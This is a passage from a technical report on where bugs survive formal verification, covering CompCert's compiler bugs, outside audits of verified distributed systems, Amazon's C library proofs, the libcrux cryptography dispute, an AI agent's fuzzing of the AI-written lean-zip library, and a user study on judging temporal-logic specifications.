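Some wrong or missing requirements are probably never recorded as bugs. In June 2026, Proofcraft proved the correctness of a version of seL4 on RISC-V for mixed-criticality systems, in which programs of differing importance share a processor and some must meet deadlines. The Foundation considers this version indispensable for uses such as cars, and it required wide-ranging changes to the kernel and its interface. Carmakers needed something that the original specification didn't provide, but the developers recorded it as a new feature. The NASA study would also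 have missed such an omission, because it counted only departures from written requirements.

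## CompCert: where a verified compiler has gone wrong

A proof about C code is of little use if the compiler translates the code wrongly. The seL4 team first assumed that their compiler was right and later checked its output. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues instead proved a compiler, CompCert, correct. It translates C into assembly language, a readable form of a processor's instructions. According to the CompCert project's news, CompCert passed a qualification in March 2026 for an onboard computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler.

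### The theorem and its conditions

The CompCert manual states the theorem for every source program $S$ and compiled program $C$. If the compiler turns $S$ into $C$ without reporting an error, the observable behavior of $C$ improves on one of the behaviors allowed for $S$. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, gives a version for programs that have only one possible behavior:

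$$\text{if } Comp(S) = OK(C), \;\; S \Downarrow B \;\text{ and }\; B \notin Wrong, \;\text{ then }\; C \Downarrow B$$

Here $Comp(S) = OK(C)$ means that compilation succeeds, and $S \Downarrow B$ means that running $S$ produces behavior $B$. $Wrong$ is the set of behaviors in which a program does something that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

The first condition is that compilation succeeds. As Leroy points out, a useless compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. The specification is deliberately weak here, because programmers notice at once when the compiler rejects a program, whereas wrong code can stay hidden for years. Leroy relies on testing to show that the compiler accepts the programs people care about.

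The second condition is that the source program has no undefined behavior. Without it, the theorem would rule out useful optimizations. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then runs normally even though the source program went wrong. Someone else therefore has to show that the source is free of undefined behavior, of which the 1999 C standard describes 191 kinds.

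C also leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order for evaluating a function's arguments, so the compiled program only has to match one of the behaviors C allows. This is much like seL4, whose code only has to do something its specification allows.

"Observable behavior" covers a program's input and output, its accesses to variables marked volatile (which hardware may read or change), and whether and how the program ends. It excludes running time and memory use, so correctly compiled brake software could still respond too late.

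The theorem also covers only the middle of the compiler's work. $S$ is a tree-shaped data structure that the compiler builds after reading the program's text, and $C$ is a data structure that the compiler later prints as assembly text. The compiler translates $S$ to $C$ in 15 passes, each with its own proof. The parser, unverified in early versions, now has a proof too. There is still no proof for the preprocessor, the "elaboration" step that simplifies the program and adds types, the printing of assembly text, or the external assembler and linker that produce the final executable. By the manual's estimate, the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimization.

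Finally, the theorem depends on mathematical definitions of C and of each processor's instructions. People wrote these definitions from the C standard and the processor manuals, and the proof can't rule out mistakes they made in doing so. Differences between definitions can also prevent the proofs of two verified programs from being combined. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, on why CompCert would not complete seL4's chain of proof. The two projects use different logics, and Heiser could not be certain that they assume the same meaning for C.

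When all the conditions hold, the theorem implies that anything proved about every observable behavior of the source program is also true of the compiled program.

### Testing with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with a tool called Csmith. It works as follows:

1. Csmith generates a random C program that avoids undefined behavior and doesn't depend on the compiler's choices, so compilers for the same type of machine should all produce the same output.
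2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. Each compiled version runs and prints a checksum of the program's global variables.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the majority result usually shows which.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on valid programs and also silently produced wrong code. Most of the reports concerned two widely used open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM:

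| Part of the compiler | GCC bugs | LLVM bugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Front end (reads the program) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (optimizes it) | 49 | 75 |
| Back end (produces instructions) | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes the first silent error its testing found in CompCert, which involved a function that returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0. This bug and five others like it were in front-end code that the proof did not cover. Partly in response, the main CompCert developer extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had gone wrong.

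Two more bugs led to an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of stack memory, where a program keeps its local variables. PowerPC stores the offset in this instruction as a signed 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor had no such limit, so the instruction counted as valid in the proof.

According to Yang and colleagues, CompCert's developers left this limit out of the model because they assumed the assembler would reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject them, so no wrong code got through and a programmer would have seen a failed build. The same type of mistake has recurred. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017), a commercial version, fixed an overflow on Arm processors that occurred when large stack frames put the return address 4 kB or more away. Monniaux and Boulmé describe another such mistake on 64-bit Arm, which the assembler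 also rejected, but they warn that the assembler may not catch every wrong value.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 and found no case where it generated wrong code. None of the bugs they found in CompCert resembled the middle-end bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested.

Careful programming alone doesn't explain well why Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the proved parts of CompCert. Csmith found six such bugs in CompCert's unproved front end and none in GCC's, so CompCert did better than GCC only where it had a proof. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GCC, which performs many more optimizations, including loop optimizations, which CompCert still lacks. Csmith's test programs also contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so the clean result doesn't extend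 to those features.

Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, later repeated the test on newer versions. CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 each compiled a million random programs without a detectable error, and the 2.1 test made heavy use of inlining, an optimization that copies one function's code into another. With their optimizers off, GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) together made one mistake in the two runs. Turning off optimization therefore gives much of the same reliability on programs like these, but according to the CompCert manual, CompCert's code generally runs about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code.

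Leroy replied that Csmith had found many missing cases in CompCert's new support for 64-bit integers, which made the compiler stop with an internal error. These failures don't violate the correctness theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces code.

### Two wrong answers from version 2.4

Most C projects consist of many files that programmers compile separately and then link. CompCert supported this, but its original theorem covered only a complete program in a single file. In *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues extended the proof to linked files in less than two person-months of work, and found two bugs in CompCert 2.4 while doing so.

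The first bug needs two files. One declares a constant pointer, `xptr`, whose value comes from elsewhere, and the other sets that pointer to the address of a variable `x`. The first file then runs these lines:

```c
x = 1;
*xptr = 0;    /* this also sets x to 0 */
printf("%d\n", x + x);
```

The program should have printed 0 but printed 2. When CompCert compiled the first file, it found a constant with no initial value and inferred that `xptr` couldn't point to `x`. It therefore treated `x` as still equal to 1 and replaced `x + x` with 2.

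This conclusion would have been sound in a single-file program, because no other file could have given the pointer a value. The faulty analysis was in the proved part of the compiler and met its specification, but the specification was too weak for anyone who links files, as nearly every C programmer does.

Kang and colleagues found the bug because the stronger theorem added the requirement that whatever the compiler infers from one file remain true when other files are linked with it. Most of CompCert's analyses already met this requirement, but this one didn't. CompCert 2.5 fixed the bug by ignoring the "constant" label on variables that another file defines. Version 2.7 extended CompCert's own theorem to separate compilation.

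According to a page from Seoul National University, the second bug occurs even without linking. CompCert translates some operations on 64-bit integers into calls to helper functions. One helper, `__i64_dtos`, converts a floating-point number to an integer. If a program defines its own `__i64_dtos` that always returns 3, CompCert 2.4 uses that function instead of the helper. Converting 5.0 to an integer then gives 3 instead of 5.

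The proof should have ruled this out, but it relied on an axiom, a statement the proof checker accepts without proof, and this axiom was false. It described `get_helpers`, a function written in OCaml, outside the proof. The axiom implied that whenever `get_helpers` succeeded, the source program had not defined any of the helpers itself, but the function never checked this. The developers replaced the function with one they wrote and proved inside the proof system, which made the axiom unnecessary.

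Whether the printed 3 counts as a miscompilation is debatable. The C standard reserves names like `__i64_dtos`, so a program that defines one has undefined behavior, and Kang and colleagues concede that CompCert's output was "technically legal". They still call the reliance on a false axiom a bug, and they are right, because it can undermine other conclusions too.

More random testing of the same kind would not have found either bug, because Csmith's programs are self-contained and avoid undefined behavior, while the first bug requires a second file and the second requires a reserved name. The attempt to prove a stronger theorem exposed both, just as the later attempt to prove confidentiality exposed hidden channels in seL4.

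### Parts that still require trust

Monniaux and Boulmé examined every part of CompCert where an error could lead to wrong code, in the official releases and in two research versions. They began with the proof checker, Coq (now called Rocq), in which developers have found about one critical bug a year. One bug let users prove a false statement by defining a type with more than 255 cases.

They don't consider bugs in the proof checker a serious danger to CompCert. For one to cause harm, a developer would have to trigger it by accident while proving a wrong optimization, reviewers would have to overlook it, and the error would have to be too rare for tests to catch. This seems convincing, but it assumes that nobody is deliberately looking for bugs in the checker.

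Axioms carry a different risk, because a mistake in one can make the proofs that rely on it vacuous. For example, an axiom declaring a non-negative integer less than 10 is harmless, but if the developer types 0 instead of 10, no such integer exists. Developers can guard against this mistake by first proving that a suitable integer exists.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs that came from axioms about outside code, or from the tool that translates CompCert's Coq code into OCaml so that it can run. The false axiom in version 2.4 was a bug of the first kind, but the developers had removed it years earlier. Monniaux and Boulmé suspect that academics give these two risks more attention than they deserve.

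The bugs they did find were more ordinary. Two were in the front end's elaboration rules, in corner cases that real programs seldom contain. In one, CompCert confused two variables with the same name and gave an array three elements instead of four.

Most bugs were at the very end of the compiler, in the unproved code that expands and prints instructions:

- CompCert printed some instructions that multiply and add in one step with their operands in the wrong order. It uses these instructions only when a programmer explicitly asks for them, so the error stayed hidden.
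- A research version, CompCert-KVX, printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. Random test programs exposed this.
- The code for copying a block of memory contained a wrong test for whether two registers were the same. On four types of processor, this could silently produce wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé attribute these errors to tedious code with many cases, a lack of systematic tests, and the difficulty of keeping two descriptions of the same instruction consistent when they are in separate files. These problems are common in software engineering, and Monniaux and Boulmé recommend the standard remedy of testing every case.

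Later fixes mostly fit this pattern. The change history in CompCert's *Release 3.16* (2025) lists a 2024 fix for a wrong subtraction instruction in the code that reserves stack memory on Windows. In February 2026, version 3.17 fixed errors in how the front end handled `switch` statements and in how the compiler evaluated some expressions at compile time.

A 2023 fix to CompCert concerned the tail-call optimization, in which a function gives up its stack memory before calling another function as its last step. If the first function accepts a variable number of arguments, the record of those arguments may be in the memory it has just given up. CompCert now turns the optimization off for such functions. All of CompCert's optimizations have proofs, so the formal definition of C probably didn't describe that record accurately.

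Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that none of the problems were in the verified parts, which is true in the sense that no proved pass violated its theorem. But the linking bug was in a proved analysis, and the tail-call bug was apparently in a proved optimization. A programmer whose software gives the wrong answer has little reason to care whether the faulty pass met its specification.

### Correct code, wrong processor

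Some errors in CompCert's models of processors have caused no wrong code. CompCert's *Release 3.5* (2019) corrected two, one in how PowerPC interprets register 0 when calculating some addresses and the other in a flag that x86 processors set after comparing floating-point numbers. The developers reported that the compiler's output was right in both cases, but that they had proved it correct "against the wrong specification". This can happen when the compiled code never depends on the detail that is wrong in the model.

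Such errors can survive for a long time. In *A more precise, more correct stack and register model for CompCert*, Barany discusses a lemma that had hardly changed since 2006. According to the lemma, reading any register returns whatever value was last written to it. This is false on real hardware, because a 64-bit value doesn't fit in a 32-bit register. The proof checker had correctly accepted the lemma, since the model put no limit on what a register could hold. Barany noticed the problem only while trying to model a processor that combines pairs of 32-bit registers into 64-bit ones.

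A harmless error in a model can become harmful when the compiler changes. Monniaux and Boulmé describe instructions that overwrote the register holding a function's return address, where execution continues after the function ends. CompCert's specification of these instructions omitted this effect. The omission caused no trouble because CompCert had saved the address elsewhere. But compilers often skip saving it in functions that call no others, and CompCert already does so to some extent on PowerPC. If the developers had added this optimization for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, every proof would have succeeded, but some programs would have returned to the wrong place.

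CompCert also assumes that a program's requests for memory always succeed. In theory, an optimization that has been proved correct could therefore delete a programmer's check for running out of memory. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimization in CompCert that does this.

They think the most useful next step would be to check CompCert's processor models, and its conventions for working with other compiled code, against real platforms. Researchers have already tested a separate formal model of Arm processors against Arm's validation suite, but CompCert can't use that model directly because its processor model is more abstract.

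### Where the faults belong

The table sorts the main examples by the five places where an error can survive a proof. The examples are a selection, so the rows can't be turned into percentages.

| Fault | Location | Effect | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result from a signed comparison, and five similar bugs | Unproved front end | Wrong code | (d) |
| Stack offset too large for PowerPC | Processor model | Failed build | (c) |
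| Linked files print 2 instead of 0 | Proved analysis | Wrong code | (b) |
| Programmer's function replaces a helper | Unproved code with a false axiom | Wrong result, but from an undefined program | (d) |
| Array with three elements instead of four | Unproved front end | Wrong code | (d) |
| Multiply-and-add operands in the wrong order | Unproved printing | Wrong code | (d) |
| Memory copy with a wrong register test | Unproved expansion | Wrong code | (d) |
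| Return-address register missing from a specification | Model of expanded instructions | None known | (c) or (d) |
| PowerPC register 0 and the x86 flag | Processor model | None known | (c) |
| Tail calls with variable arguments | Proved optimization | Possible wrong code | Probably (b) or (c) |

Most of the wrong code comes from faulty software outside the proof, place (d). As with seL4, this supports the clustering claim only if "assumptions" is read broadly. Printing two operands in the wrong order is a coding mistake, and extending the proof would remove many mistakes like it. The developers have extended the proof repeatedly, for example in 2021 to cover the handling of bit fields, which pack several small values into one word of memory.

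The processor models are harder to classify. This report treats them as assumptions about hardware, but CompCert's developers call an error in one a wrong specification. By their definition, the table would contain as many as five specification errors instead of one or two.

None of these faults began with a wrong requirement, place (a), and nobody has traced one to the proof checker, place (e). The absence of wrong requirements is probably due more to the nature of compilers than to proof. The C standard had already set out what a C compiler should do, and decades of use had exposed some of its contradictions. CompCert's developers could also compare its output with that of GCC and LLVM. Developers of a new payroll system or a spacecraft's landing software usually have neither a detailed public standard nor other programs that do the same job.

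## Audits that searched verified software for bugs

Developers found many of the seL4 and CompCert faults themselves, often while extending a proof. In an audit, outsiders look for bugs in a verified program, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested CompCert with random programs. Auditors can also read specifications that have caused no trouble, so they may find errors that no user would report.

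### Three verified distributed systems

Many online services keep copies of the same data on several servers so they can keep running when one fails. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on which requests to carry out and in what order. These protocols are hard to implement correctly because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and a server can crash at any moment.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) audited three research prototypes that had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar gives a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means that anybody who can see an effect can also see its cause.

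The auditors read the code, specifications and documentation, wrote test cases, and ran the systems with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They found 16 bugs: two in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. These parts typically contain only a few hundred lines of code.

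One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet and concerned repeated requests:

1. A client asks the servers to add one to a counter. The reply gets lost, so the client sends the request again.
2. IronFleet numbers each client's requests, so it recognizes the repeat and doesn't add one again.
3. The specification didn't require this. The auditors changed seven lines of code to turn the check off, and the proof still succeeded.
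4. With the check off, the counter goes up by two.

The auditors also combined IronFleet's specification with the specification of its counter program and proved that a single operation could set the counter to any value.

The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. One client uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and a second client reads both. The program should have checked that any client that sees the post also sees the photo. Instead it checked that the post wasn't empty, and it ran that check only if the post contained the word "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

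Neither error made the existing software misbehave, but both would have let a faulty program pass. The shim-layer bugs, by contrast, affected servers as they ran. In Chapar, one of them broke causal consistency:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B, on another server, reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
3. The network delivers A's first update, "NA", to client C's server a second time.
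4. That server checks only that it has already applied every update that "NA" depends on. It has, so it applies "NA" again and overwrites "Request".
5. Client C reads "Reply" but finds "NA" under `key`. C can see the effect without its cause.

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, and its proof is valid under that assumption. But the shim layer sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can duplicate, reorder or lose packets. The fault was in software outside the proof, place (d), though it could also be classed as a false assumption about the network. A lost packet caused a different problem in Chapar. The server never received the update and then refused later updates that depended on it.

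Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi could also lose data if it crashed while saving a snapshot, because it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one.

One crash happened in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function lists the log entries that a lagging server has missed, calling itself once for each entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the stack memory and crashed the leading server. The lagging server could then crash each new leader. The proof didn't account for stack memory, so this bug fits (c), a false assumption about the machine.

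The tool bugs fit (e), and two of them together made IronFleet's build tool accept and compile any program, including one that asserted something false. IronFleet's download included a 64-bit version of the prover Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed whenever it started. The build tool should have stopped then, but it first looked for a summary line that counted errors, found a count that left out the crash, and never reached the later message reporting the crash. Because of the third tool bug, interrupting verification on Linux or macOS produced a report that the files had passed. None of the tool bugs was in the core code for reasoning about proofs.

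Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 16 bugs to wrong assumptions, using the term broadly to cover specifications, tools and unverified code. All 16 support the clustering claim in that broad sense, but only three do if the claim is limited to specification errors and false beliefs about the world.

### The protocols and their unverified counterparts

The auditors searched the three systems for more than eight months. They looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols and found none.

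For comparison, they read bug reports from March 2015 to March 2016 for the unverified systems LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. After discarding minor bugs, they had 555 reports, of which 12 concerned protocols. Each of the four systems had at least one protocol bug.

Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare total bug counts in verified and unverified systems. The unverified systems had large development teams and many more features and users, and nobody had searched them by hand for bugs in the same way.

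The proportions can still be compared in a rough way. In the unverified systems, 46 reports concerned communication, recovery, or logging and snapshots, which is roughly the work that a shim layer does, or about four reports for every protocol bug. At the same ratio, we would expect about three protocol bugs alongside the 11 shim-layer bugs in the verified systems. Finding none, especially after such a long search, is good evidence that the proofs worked, but three is few enough that luck could have played a part.

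Protocol bugs were also only about 2% of the 555 reports. Data storage on individual servers accounted for 230 and management tools for 160. The verified prototypes had few such features. A production system built around a verified protocol would need those features, so most of the bugs its users reported might still be ordinary coding mistakes in unverified parts.

### Amazon's proofs under a different tool

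*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) audited aws-c-common, a C library from Amazon Web Services that supplies basic data structures to other Amazon software. Amazon's engineers had written 169 small proofs covering more than 20,000 lines of code. Like a unit test, each proof sets up some data, calls one function and checks the result. Unlike a unit test, it leaves some values unspecified, such as a list's contents, and a tool called CBMC checks all the possibilities at once.

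This method, bounded model checking, usually limits the size of the data, for example to lists up to a certain length. Its guarantee is weaker than seL4's because it could miss a bug that appears only in longer lists.

The auditors spent a year adapting all 169 proofs to SeaHorn, a tool some of them had helped develop, and 153 of the proofs to another tool, KLEE. They reported no new bugs in the library but described six in the specifications.

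The most consequential bug was in the definition of a valid byte buffer. A buffer has a pointer to memory, a capacity (the number of bytes it can hold) and a length (the number in use). The definition required the memory to have at least as many writable bytes as the length, when it should have used the capacity. A buffer with a length of zero, a capacity of 100 bytes and no allocated memory therefore counted as valid, but a function that relied on the capacity and wrote one byte would fail.

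This was a weak specification. Every correct buffer satisfied it, so no unit test failed, and it remained in place for at least two years. Amazon's proofs happened to set up buffers that always had memory.

The auditors first assumed that memory requests always succeed, and noticed that SeaHorn could no longer reach some of the checks. When they let requests fail, one of the proofs that used the definition failed, and the counterexample led them to the error. Their report prompted Amazon to review all its CBMC proofs, where it found many similar problems.

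Another of the six bugs was in a proof about multiplication. The library function returns an error when a product is too large for 64 bits. The proof should have confirmed that the product was too large, but it checked whether the *sum* of the two numbers would be. The product of $2^{32}$ and $2^{32}$ doesn't fit in 64 bits, for example, but their sum does. Amazon's engineers had missed this because, to save time, they had limited one of the numbers to zero or the largest possible value, and the wrong check gives the right answer for both.

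Amazon corrected the check by using CBMC's own overflow test. But Amazon also replaced the library's multiplication function with the same test when compiling the library for CBMC, so the new proof compared the test with itself and ran none of the code that customers use.

One of the six was an over-strong specification, but it also lasted at least two years. A helper function that compared text returned "different" for an empty string and an empty buffer. CBMC never reached that case under Amazon's original assumption about memory, so nobody saw a correct program fail verification.

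The paper reports no new bugs in the library, but its appendix describes an error in a function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros. The function reads the memory in a way that the C language leaves undefined, so it can return "false" for a block that is all zeros. CBMC had never examined this function, because Amazon substituted a different version for verification. Priya and colleagues don't know whether the error affects the library in production, or what other bugs remain in the specifications.

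### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptography is a popular field for formal verification, partly because public standards define exactly what the software must compute. Cryspen's libcrux is a cryptography library written in Rust that is only partly verified. In November 2025, a fault was disclosed that made libcrux produce wrong results on some processors. According to GCVE's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the fault could give two parties incorrect shared secrets and make signatures invalid. The mistake was in unverified code used in place of a processor instruction.

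The consultancy Symbolic Software used this fault to question the whole idea of "high assurance" in its post *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (February 5, 2026). The post also reported five new vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. In hpke-rs, an encryption library, a 32-bit message counter could wrap around to zero. The software would then reuse numbers that must differ for every message, and an attacker could forge messages under one common cipher.

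Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, published the company's reply on February 12. He wrote that bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified components, while large verified components had remained free of them. He admitted introducing the November fault himself, in code that his own test machines never ran. He noted that the library was still a pre-release version and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and said he would be very interested to hear of one.

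Symbolic Software responded the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which describes three bugs. All three concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Two were errors in the mathematical specification, and one was a false statement in a proof.

One specification error was a wrong constant. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3,328 and compresses them to $d$ bits before sending them. To decompress a value $y$, the standard multiplies it by $3329/2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Software can round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

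$$\text{standard: } \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor \qquad \text{specification: } \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 1664}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but whoever wrote the specification seems to have used it for both operations.

| Bits ($d$) | Compressed value ($y$) | Standard | Specification |
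|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input for all the sizes ML-KEM uses. The claim is right for every size except 11 bits, where the formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

The other specification error was a missing step in encryption. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM converts them to another form, much as an audio program might convert a sound into frequencies. The specification multiplied two polynomials in this form and added the result to ordinary polynomials without converting it back. The same file did the conversion correctly in two other places.

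In both cases, the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification would therefore have exposed both errors, as happened with seL4. But nobody completed the proof, and Cryspen's build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant module without checking it, so the errors remained.

The false statement, in a proof about a function that reads 12-bit numbers, was that each number fits in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied it from the 1-bit version of the function and forgotten to change the 1 to 12. Again, the checker had never run on the proof, because the build skipped slow proofs by default and Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled them. The problem fits (e) because the tools accepted a false proof, although the checker itself may have been sound.

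Bhargavan's post responded to the earlier reports, not to these three bugs. The bugs don't contradict his sentence about verified code if "code" means the program that users run, because none of them made libcrux compute a wrong result. But Cryspen's status page listed the modules as fully verified even though the build had accepted their proofs without checking them. Bhargavan also wrote that developers must reverify all the code before merging any change. If Symbolic Software is right about the build settings, developers could merge changes to these modules without reverifying them. Symbolic Software therefore has a stronger case against the documentation than against the code.

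A few days later, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported three more problems in the library's version of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Two were departures from the published standard in running code. The third was in the specification of an Intel processor instruction on which some proofs relied.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from the consultancy, counts 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. It also finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography library, but large differences in how the two projects documented their proofs and ran them automatically.

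Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits, and in May 2026 it released a library that competes with hpke-rs. Cryspen's business depends on trust in formal verification. According to its *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off, CE Labs, in June 2026 to concentrate on verification tools. It has since renamed itself pereq.

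They also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software (2026) complains that Cryspen closed all four of its proposed fixes and later adopted them. Cryspen's advisory of February 12, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the fixed faults. Anybody can check the specification errors without trusting either company, by comparing the formulas with the published standard.

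### A search for bugs in lean-zip

AI agents wrote both the program and the proofs in the most recent of these cases. Ten of them built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in the language Lean. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than one gigabyte:

$$decompress(compress(data)) = data$$

This theorem would be a weak specification on its own, because a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip's other proofs cover parts of the compression format and its checksums. The theorem also applies only to files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, but an attacker can send a decompressor any file.

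In April 2026, a blogger set an AI agent, Claude, to search lean-zip for bugs and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code had been verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the program, totaling 105,823,818 executions. It also wrote 48 malicious files modeled on known attacks against zlib and used several tools that detect memory errors.

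The search found two defects, both triggered by a 156-byte ZIP file whose header contained a false size for the compressed data.

lean-zip's archive reader, which unpacks ZIP files, passed the size from the header to Lean's function for reading files without checking it. If the header gave a size of several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the size in the header with the size of the file. The archive reader had no theorems even before the blogger removed those about other parts of lean-zip.

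The more serious defect was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If the header claims the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around:

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes but lets the reading function write almost $2^{64}$, so the file's contents overwrite other parts of memory. When the blogger wrote, the error affected every version of Lean and a fix was awaiting approval.

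Both defects were in place (d), software outside the proofs. An attempt to prove that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have failed on the original code, and correcting that code would have protected lean-zip from both defects. Other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

The blogger found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code and considered that the remarkable result. Verification contributed to it, but so did Lean, which prevents many memory errors even in unverified programs. A comparable search of an unverified Lean program would help show how much each contributed.

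### What each audit could find

The table sorts the faults by place. The libcrux row uses Kobeissi's 13, so it includes the faults in Cryspen's other libraries.

| Audit | (b) Specification | (c) False assumption | (d) Outside the proof | (e) Tools | What it could easily miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | Faults in the operating system, hardware and core of the verifier, which were out of scope |
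| Amazon's C library | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Properties for which Amazon had written no proof |
| libcrux | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 | Mistakes in the published standards |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Specification errors, and wrong output without a crash |

The rows differ in large part because the audits used different methods. Priya and colleagues worked on the proofs themselves, and nearly everything they found was in the specifications. The lean-zip search couldn't have found a specification error, because the blogger had deleted the specifications. Column totals would therefore be weak evidence about verified software in general.

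However, the auditors found no case among the ten errors under (b) in which the running program had followed the wrong specification. The known crashes and wrong results came from code outside the proofs or from the machine's limits. The audits thus show that specification errors are easy enough to find in verified projects, but they don't support the claim that such errors cause most of the remaining failures.

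One reason may be that developers had tested and used the code, whereas a specification is not exercised in this way. A specification error is more dangerous when programmers write or change code to match it. This seems to have happened in HACL*, an older verified cryptography library that Firefox and Linux use. Bhargavan reports that over nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. But users more often found bugs in the unverified supporting code, which had 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

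No audit found a wrong requirement, place (a), and none had a good way to look for one, since that would have meant asking users what they needed. The disagreement over repeated requests in IronFleet came closest. IronFleet's developers already knew that the specification allowed a request to be carried out twice, and thought the application using IronFleet could remove the duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues counted this as a bug because applications generally expect the library to remove them. The developers left the specification unchanged and added a comment to the source code explaining what it didn't cover.

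## Experiments on catching a wrong specification

Outside auditors spent more than eight months on three distributed systems and found two specification errors. Most projects have no outside auditors, so somebody on the team has to read the specification and judge whether it rules out everything it should. A few experiments have measured how well people do this.

### Does this rule guarantee a win?

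In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to get a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each rule was a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true of a signal and when. For example, a formula might require a quantity to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

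For each rule and starting position, participants chose one of three answers:

- **Valid:** every plan that follows the rule wins the game for blue.
- **Invalid, no plan:** the rule is impossible to follow.
- **Invalid, blue can lose:** at least one plan follows the rule and still loses, so the rule is a weak specification.

This is close to asking whether the requirement $R$ follows from the specification $S$. Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but half the rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, higher than the average participant.

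Participants judged rules valid more often than not, whether the rules were valid or let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there. This is a bad habit for a reviewer, because a weak specification nearly always allows some good behavior as well as the bad behavior the reviewer has to find.

Scores rose modestly with self-reported familiarity with formal methods (correlation 0.28). The 13 people who called themselves familiar were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

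Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the notation made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle.

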